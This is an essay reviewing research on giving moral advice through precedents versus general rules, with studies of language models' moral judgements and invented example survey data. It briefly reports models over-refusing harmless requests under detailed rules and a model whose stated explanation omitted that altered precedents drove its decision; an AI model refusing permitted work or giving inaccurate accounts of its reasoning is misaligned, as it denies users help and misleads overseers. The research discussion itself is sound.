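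Ronald Dworkin held that past decisions guide a judge only when the judge interprets them through the principles that best justify them. The judge first discards any interpretation that doesn't fit most of the important precedents or that states no principle of justice, then chooses from the rest the one that gives the whole record its strongest moral justification. Both the need rule and the control rule fit all eight dinner verdicts, so Dworkin would have the judge ask which is the better moral account of promises. His method thus explicitly relies on moral argument as well as the votes.

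Caputo illustrates Dworkin's point with piety, which some people show by removing a head covering to pray and others by putting one on. An observer who compared only the actions would class them as opposites unless they knew that both express piety. But a judge's decisions under Dworkin's method are hard to predict from outside because each judge, as Dworkin conceded, comes to rely partly by instinct on a personal working conception of the law.

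Sunstein's view faces the objection that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways. To choose between A and D, as he acknowledges, "one needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences", and the cases don't provide one. He replies that general principles leave a judge even freer. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman. Holmes offered an analogy, but Sunstein thinks the decision rested on an appeal to the general welfare that nobody had checked against narrower principles and comparable cases. Sunstein also holds that firm judgements about particular cases deserve priority over theory, though in later work he concedes that analogy needs some theory to direct it.

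Caputo concludes that neither view is sufficient alone and proposes combining them. People would choose principles, a model would generate cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and explain their decisions. When people who chose different principles reach the same verdict, the system would record their agreement for use in later cases. Caputo also objects to having experts decide which facts to vary, because this excludes the concerns of groups not represented among the experts. He would instead let a model explore the variations more freely. That would remove one bias but might add another, since models mention a narrower range of values than people do. Nobody has yet tested the combined method, and Caputo calls for experiments.

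### Where the general rule can return

If an adviser picks D as the precedent for the sofa because "somebody asked for your help", the same reason would excuse you for missing dinner to help choose a neighbour's curtains. The adviser has written no rule, but whatever makes D count as similar acts as one, so the overgeneralisation now occurs when cases are retrieved and selected.

A poor precedent is especially hard to notice when a program measures similarity by comparing texts. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) used text similarity to match posts from the quarrels forum, then asked people how alike the matched situations were. They found 37 percent of the pairs dissimilar, and their ratings had no significant relation to the program's measure. The closest text can therefore be a poor precedent, which matters when text similarity breaks a tie. The measure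 may still be useful for finding candidates, since the test covered only pairs that the program already considered close.

Language models can make a similar mistake when they judge cases directly, by overlooking the moral difference that one changed word makes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats. They also thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The four models tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

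A defender of precedents can accept that comparing cases involves some generalisation, but reply that it is local and open to inspection. The rule "You may break a promise to help someone" applies to every promise and every kind of help, whereas "The sofa could have waited, like the better invitation" only has to justify one verdict, and a reader can look at both cases and dispute the comparison. If people later decide that helping neighbours deserves more credit, they can add that decision to the collection without rewriting a rule that also covers hospital visits.

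This reply is good when the adviser states how the past case resembles the new one. Chen and Zhang left that step out to save effort, and GPT-4 Turbo only labelled each past case "relevant" or "not relevant". Its input also included the past verdicts, so it could have selected precedents to fit a conclusion it would have given anyway.

### Can models tell which differences matter?

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested a skill that the reply assumes models have. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of simplified legal cases with four facts each, and a chart showing which facts support which broader concerns. The models had to find every significant distinction, which is a difference that could justify a different outcome and that no other fact makes up for. In the dinner example, the lack of an injury distinguishes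 the sofa case from the first aid case. That difference would no longer be significant if the sofa case had another fact that supports the same concern, such as a neighbour trapped under the sofa.

Models were accurate when they only had to list the differences. When they had to identify all the significant ones, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 11 to 34 percent. On average, they wrote longer reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. The scoring was strict, since a single missing or extra item made an answer wrong. Newer models may do better. However, the models were given a chart specifying which concerns mattered, whereas a moral adviser would have to work that out.

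Other evidence favours cases over long lists of rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares detailed written safety rules with a short general rule plus illustrative cases. Two models trained on reasoning from cases were better at resisting harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than models trained on reasoning from the detailed rules. Jin and colleagues suggest that detailed rules make a model focus too much on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. But the rules and the cases also differed in length and detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of cases. The models were also small and are now old, and refusing dangerous requests is a narrower task than giving moral advice.

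In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much more recent models decide requests for refunds, repairs and similar claims under a written policy. Each request came with three past cases. The researchers chose borderline requests and wrote the past cases as near-copies of them, changing the facts so that some clearly deserved approval and others clearly did not. They could then change the recorded verdicts and the facts separately.

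One guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. When shown three weak claims marked as denied, it never approved it. When the researchers changed only those three verdicts to "approve", it approved the refund all six times. When they removed the verdicts, it approved the refund all six times if shown the weak claims and never if shown strong ones, such as a rental with no water at all.

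The table gives the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, over 65 requests.

| Model | Past verdicts changed from "deny" to "approve" | Past facts changed from weak claims to strong ones, no verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (no clear effect) | −19.0 |
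| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (no clear effect) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (no clear effect) | −27.2 |

The last column suggests that a model may not treat similar cases alike, because a strong claim made a borderline one look worse. If the same thing happened with the dinner, the sofa would look like a poor excuse beside the first aid and a good one beside the better invitation, which is the reverse of following the nearest precedent. This can be sound reasoning, since lawyers also distinguish a new case from a stronger one. It may also be a contrast effect, like a grey patch that looks darker beside a white one. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

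Correct precedents did not always help either. Three people judged some of the requests using the written policy, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with their consensus in 94.9 percent of its decisions when it saw no past cases. When a keyword search supplied correctly decided cases, its agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7. DeepSeek's agreement rose by 20.5 points when the three past verdicts matched the human answer and fell by 18.6 when they contradicted it. The gains that Chen and Zhang found with GPT-4 Turbo may therefore not carry over to the strongest current models. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues let the model weigh the cases freely and compared its decisions with human answers on only 39 requests. Nearly all of these were close calls that the policy did not directly decide.

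The hot-water case also makes it harder to claim that reasoning from precedents is open to inspection. After the researchers changed the three verdicts, one of DeepSeek's explanations for approving the refund cited the policy's clause on advertised amenities, although the changed verdicts had led it to approve. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced their effect only from 39 points to 29. To find out what a precedent contributed, a reader therefore has to test it as well as read the stated likeness. For the sofa, one could change the recorded verdict on the first-aid case to "wrong", then remove the case, and see whether the advice changes each time.

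## Testing general advice, and what people do with it

In the dinner survey, only case G supported adding "without notice" to "Do not break a promise for your own convenience". Finding out whether notice matters in other situations requires new cases, a search for counterexamples, and further questions to the respondents. The votes in the worked example below are invented.

Researchers should first write down what the rule covers. For example, they might define breaking a promise "for your own convenience" as breaking one you could have kept, only for your own comfort or pleasure. Breaking a promise because your boss ordered you to work overtime would then fall outside the rule. Settling this in advance stops researchers from later dismissing a counterexample as irrelevant.

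### Held-out cases

A hundred new respondents judge six cases. The researchers drew cases J to M at random from a list of promises that people had broken for their own convenience, and wrote cases N and P to try to make the rule fail. The person who made the promise gave notice only in L and N.

| Case | What you did | "Acceptable", out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| J | Skipped a friend's concert because you were tired | 27 |
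| K | Watched a match instead of helping a friend move house | 11 |
| L | Cancelled lunch two days ahead to have a free afternoon | 74 |
| M | Left a friend without a promised lift because it was raining | 14 |
| N | Cancelled a lift to a friend's operation the evening before, to sleep late | 6 |
| P | Went to bed instead of sending a friend a promised holiday photo | 83 |

The original rule is right about three of the four random cases (J, K and M) and wrong about L. The version with "without notice" excludes L and is right about the three cases it still covers. L is better evidence for the clause than case G was, because nobody had adjusted the rule to fit L. However, three cases without an exception still allow an exception rate of up to 63 percent.

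Testing on held-out cases exposes rules that fit only the votes they came from, but not mistakes that most respondents share. It can also miss a rule or a model that gives the right verdicts but responds to the wrong details, as Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They varied each of 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule by stating the benefit of breaking it, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with somebody close. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness made people 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule, vivid suffering 10.5 points, and a stated benefit 8 points. But most of the 22 models they tested responded most to the stated benefit.

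GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the unaltered dilemmas, and the much weaker OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on 35 percent. Yet for two of the three kinds of detail, OpenHermes's judgements shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank models this way, but they suggest that a test set should include pairs of cases that differ in one detail.

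### A search for counterexamples

Here people, or a model, try to make the rule fail by changing one detail at a time, such as the size of the promise or what the friend stands to lose. In case P, you broke a promise for your own convenience and without notice, but 83 people didn't mind, presumably because nobody was waiting up for the photo. In case N, you gave notice, so the narrower rule doesn't apply. Someone who reads "without notice" will probably conclude that giving notice is enough, but 94 people disagree.

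Both cases suggest that what matters is whether the friend is relying on you and can still make other arrangements. The researchers therefore change the rule to "Do not drop a plan that a friend is relying on just because something else suits you better, unless you tell them in time to make other arrangements."

A search like this can find rare but serious exceptions that a random sample would probably miss. It doesn't show how common they are, because the searchers chose the cases for their difficulty. It is also limited to cases the searchers can imagine. Models mention a narrower range of values than people do, which is a reason to use both in the search. Because N and P have now shaped the rule, the researchers can no longer use them to test it. Suppose the researchers draw ten more everyday cases, and the new rule agrees with the majority in nine.

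### Groups, wording and acceptance

The hundred respondents include 60 people under 40 and 40 people aged 40 or over. Most people in both groups reject skipping the concert, which 27 percent of the younger group and 28 percent of the older group find acceptable. The groups differ on cancelling lunch two days ahead, which is acceptable to 90 percent of the younger group (54 of 60) but only 50 percent of the older group (20 of 40). So although 74 percent of all respondents accept cancelling with notice, only the younger group clearly supports this exception. The margin of error for 40 people is about 15 points either way, so the older group might lean in either direction.

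This check detects a majority that depends on one part of the sample. It can't detect divisions that nobody recorded or reveal the views of people who never took part.

Some methods cannot record disagreement between people. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics that learned how to weigh four duties from an ethicist's verdicts on cases. It needed one definitive answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, whereas a written statement can report their disagreement.

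Rewording a case tests whether the votes depend on how somebody tells the story. Suppose respondents read about the cancelled lunch from the friend's point of view, and the share who find it acceptable falls from 74 to 63 percent. Most respondents still find it acceptable, but reporting only the 74 percent would overstate their support. Rewording doesn't reveal a prejudice that every version of the story brings out. A careless rewrite can also change the case, for example by implying that the friend had turned down another invitation.

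Finally, the researchers can ask the respondents whether they accept the rule. They should show it beside some of the cases it decides, because people readily accept a rule that sounds good. Suppose 91 of 100 accept "Do not break a promise for your own convenience", but only 58 still do when they learn that the rule makes cancelling the lunch wrong, while 80 accept the revised rule with the same cases beside it. This test catches rules that cover more cases than people meant. It misses rules that people accept only because they share a bias, and rules that they accept but interpret differently. Projects often leave this step out. CoVal validated its criteria on rankings of replies, and participants in OpenAI's earlier study never saw the proposals that came from their answers.

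The finished statement includes its own limits.

| Part | Text (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Advice | Do not drop a plan that a friend is relying on just because something else suits you better, unless you tell them in time to make other arrangements. |
| Scope | Plans between two friends, such as meals, lifts and help with a move. Not emergencies, orders from an employer, debts or duties to family. |
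| Agreement, no notice | 73 to 89 percent called it wrong in three random cases. |
| Agreement, two days' notice | 74 percent accepted cancelling a lunch, or 63 percent when they read the friend's side. People aged 40 or over were evenly split. |
| New cases | The rule agreed with the majority in 9 of 10. |
| Acceptance | 80 of 100 accepted the rule after seeing cases it decides. |

Many readers will remember only the first row, so the exception for notice has to be there and not in a note underneath.

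### When a rule and a judgement clash

In the tenth case, you skipped a dinner without notice, and your friend was described as dull company. This is wrong under the rule, but 56 of 100 people accepted it. The researchers could add an exception for dull friends, or keep the rule and discount the votes.

The researchers changed the rule after the cancelled lunch, so they need a reason to treat this case differently. Two days' notice changes what the friend loses, whereas a dull friend who waits alone in a restaurant loses as much as an amusing one. The researchers can test whether the word "dull" affects people's verdicts by removing it and asking again. If the share falls to 29 percent, they can show both versions to the same people and ask whether the difference should matter. They can keep the rule if most people withdraw their verdict, but should reconsider it if people explain that the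 friendship was already over and nobody expected them to come.

Reflective equilibrium means revising judgements and principles to fit each other. For language models, Brophy recommends the wide form, which also considers background theories from fields such as psychology and law. For example, research on framing effects may be a reason to trust a judgement less, and a theory of autonomy may strengthen a principle.

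Brophy objects that developers usually treat a constitution as fixed and correct only the model. He argues that the model's answers in difficult cases should sometimes lead developers to revise or reject a principle. Developers do rewrite these documents, as Anthropic did in January 2026 and OpenAI in October. But a company can rewrite its principles for many reasons, and Brophy wants a procedure that regularly treats judgements about cases as evidence against the principles.

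The danger is that anyone who may change both the rule and the judgements can make them fit. Brophy's account contains three safeguards. One is to remove hasty, self-interested or badly informed judgements at the start, for reasons unrelated to the rule. Another, which he takes from the philosopher Norman Daniels, is to require that background theories have support independent of the judgements and principles they are used to assess. Psychological evidence that people excuse mistreatment of those they find unappealing would meet this requirement, but a theory that dull people have weaker claims on their friends, invented to justify the 56 votes, would not.

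The third safeguard comes from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished research programmes that predict something new from "degenerating" ones that only explain away their failures afterwards. An exception for "lifts to operations" would fix the advice for case N but predict almost nothing about other cases. The clause about time to make other arrangements predicts that an hour's notice will excuse you from a coffee but not from looking after a friend's children. If new respondents agree, the clause is worth keeping.

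Lakatos's test is the most useful of the three because researchers can run it. Before collecting more votes, they could publish the revised rule, its predictions, and a list of every judgement they discarded, with reasons. If every discarded judgement contradicted the rule, readers would have good reason to be suspicious.

Brophy also proposes an automatic score for how well a model's judgements, principles and background theories fit together, but warns that it could oversimplify complex moral theories. A rule with a separate exception for every awkward case would score very well. He reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether his procedure produces better advice. He accepts that different people may reach different but equally coherent results, and would compare these by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. If no single result comes out ahead, an honest adviser has to report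 more than one rule.

### When a language model does the testing

Collecting a hundred votes on every new case is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model for the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva show how much these verdicts can depend on the set-up. Small edits to forum posts about quarrels, such as mentioning the weather, changed 7.5 percent of the four models' verdicts, which is no more than changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the quarrels in the third person changed 27.3 percent.

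The models also changed their verdicts when the story stayed the same. Asking them to give their explanation first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. Changes of this kind also altered 19.4 percent of verdicts from models that reason at length before answering.

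In one quarrel, a man tries to nudge his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When he ended his account by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. One could defend this change, since a person who sees nothing to apologise for may be harder to excuse, but changes caused by moving the instructions are hard to justify.

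All the models in this study are now old, and retelling a story can slightly change what it implies even when the facts stay the same. Newer models may be more consistent, but a researcher who uses one as a judge should still present each case in several formats and have people judge the cases where the model's verdict changes. Verdicts that blamed nobody were among the least stable, so the cases that most need human judges are often those where reasonable people see no clear culprit.

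A verdict can be stable, or match a human majority, and still be wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 52 compare a model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as crowdworkers' votes. Only 28 check whether the model is consistent, and 10 check whether its verdicts fall within a reasonable range. They object that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so there is no single correct answer to match. They would instead test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes.

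This is a good objection to scoring a rule on the overtime case, where people split 55 to 45, but it is much weaker for the hospital visit, which 97 of 100 people excused. A rule that classes the hospital visit as wrong has failed, whatever reasons come with it. Snoswell and colleagues themselves make an exception for extreme cases.

They also point out that nearly all test cases already identify the morally important facts, which they compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. Only three of the 69 papers test whether a model can identify when it needs more information. A real user might write "I can't face going out tonight" and leave out that it is the friend's birthday. The revised rule depends on whether the friend is relying on the plan, so an adviser has to ask about that. Tests that supply the important facts can't show whether a model will ask.

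### Are the tests too harsh?

Lazar is more optimistic about models in a later paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It re-examines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain. Strong models had met only about 60 to 75 percent of these criteria in their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists themselves and checked how many of the philosophers' points the lists included.

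| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Philosophers' points in its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

An ordinary answer has to select and organise considerations, so leaving one out doesn't show that the model failed to recognise it. This part of the argument is convincing. It also supports using models to search for counterexamples, where researchers need a long list of considerations.

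The other main result is harder to interpret. The philosophers' instructions called for general criteria, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 44 percent of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. If the original criteria unfairly required one line of argument, the rewriting fixed a fault in the test. But a more general criterion, such as "considers the effect on the friend", is also easier to meet than "notices that the friend can no longer find another lift to hospital", and the philosopher may have wanted to test for that detail. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also scored under them. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored within three points of the best model, so the revised test hardly separates weak models from strong ones.

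Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that these criteria can't show whether a recommendation follows from the considerations in the answer. No one has scored philosophers' free-form answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether 70 percent is a poor result. The paper shows that earlier tests underestimated what models notice. It gives much weaker evidence that models weigh those considerations well, as a judge of the dull-friend case would have to.

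### Advice changes people's minds

Faults in general advice would matter less if people ignored it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers then showed participants one of these answers before asking them about a runaway trolley. In one version, participants could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

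The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority judgement. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. The judgements they said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read.

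The analysis covers only 767 of 1,851 participants because the researchers had planned from the start to exclude anyone who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. The results therefore describe people who paid attention, and less attentive readers may have been less affected. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were resistant.

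Longer conversations can have lasting effects. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one version of GPT-4o reason from moral rules that forbid certain acts and another from whatever produces the most well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

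Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In half of them the act produces a better outcome overall, and in the other half it does not. Let r₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the act brings no overall benefit, and r₂ the share when it does. The standard method then estimates

concern for outcomes U = r₁ − r₂, and attachment to rules D = r₂ / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 90 percent of the acts without a benefit and 50 percent of those with one has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Counting only refusals would mix the two tendencies together, since both theories condemn pointless harm.

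Before the conversations, the two groups were alike. Immediately afterwards, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on attachment to rules, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on concern for outcomes. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. They may have, but participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

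The second experiment, with 274 Americans, is less open to this objection because it also measured willingness to vote for 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and legalised prostitution. The rule-based chatbot increased attachment to rules, and this increase was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The outcome-based chatbot had no corresponding effect on any of them, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do. These are indirect effects from a statistical model, so they don't by themselves show that overall support for the policies fell. Still, a general principle can apparently influence opinions on subjects that neither the chatbot nor the user mentioned, which is a strong reason to test its scope first.

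### What high ratings measure

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and there was no significant difference in nuance.

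These ratings measure perceived expertise, as the study's title says. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a quick reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. He sees no reason to trust the average crowdworker's judgement over Appiah's. Style may also explain some of the preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its language and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

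Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's ethical advice with Appiah's. They gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate, so that style would matter less, and their raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Raters overall found the two advisers similarly useful, and in direct comparisons they chose GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made the comparison, too few to show a real preference. In a separate experiment, 72.6 percent of people preferred a human adviser before reading any advice. Among those who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2 percent preferred the human's. Part of the difference may come from the question, since the first group chose an adviser and the second chose the more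 useful text.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for taking such ratings seriously. The letters to The Ethicist have no answer key, and readers have always judged Appiah by whether his reasoning persuades them. If informed raters can't tell that his advice is better, anyone who claims it is should explain why. In the same Scientific American article, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says that models reason about morality far better than the average person because they have learned from far more text than anyone could read. Christian Terwiesch, a co-author of the study that used expert raters, values having advice available at any time, including on subjects that people find hard to bring up with each other.

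This is a good argument for letting people use such advice as one opinion among several, but it doesn't show that the advice is sound. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, people were persuaded by arguments both for and against the same sacrifice, which can't both be right. According to Terwiesch in Penn Today, Appiah himself explains the ratings by saying that the model is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". Advice close to that average will please most raters even when the average is prejudiced or the user's situation is unusual.

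A better experiment would add a known fault to well-written advice and see whether the ratings fall. For example, raters could compare two equally polished replies to someone who wants to back out of driving a friend to hospital. One would ask whether the friend can find another driver, and the other would say that a polite message the night before is enough. If both replies scored equally well, the ratings would be measuring the quality of the prose rather than the advice.
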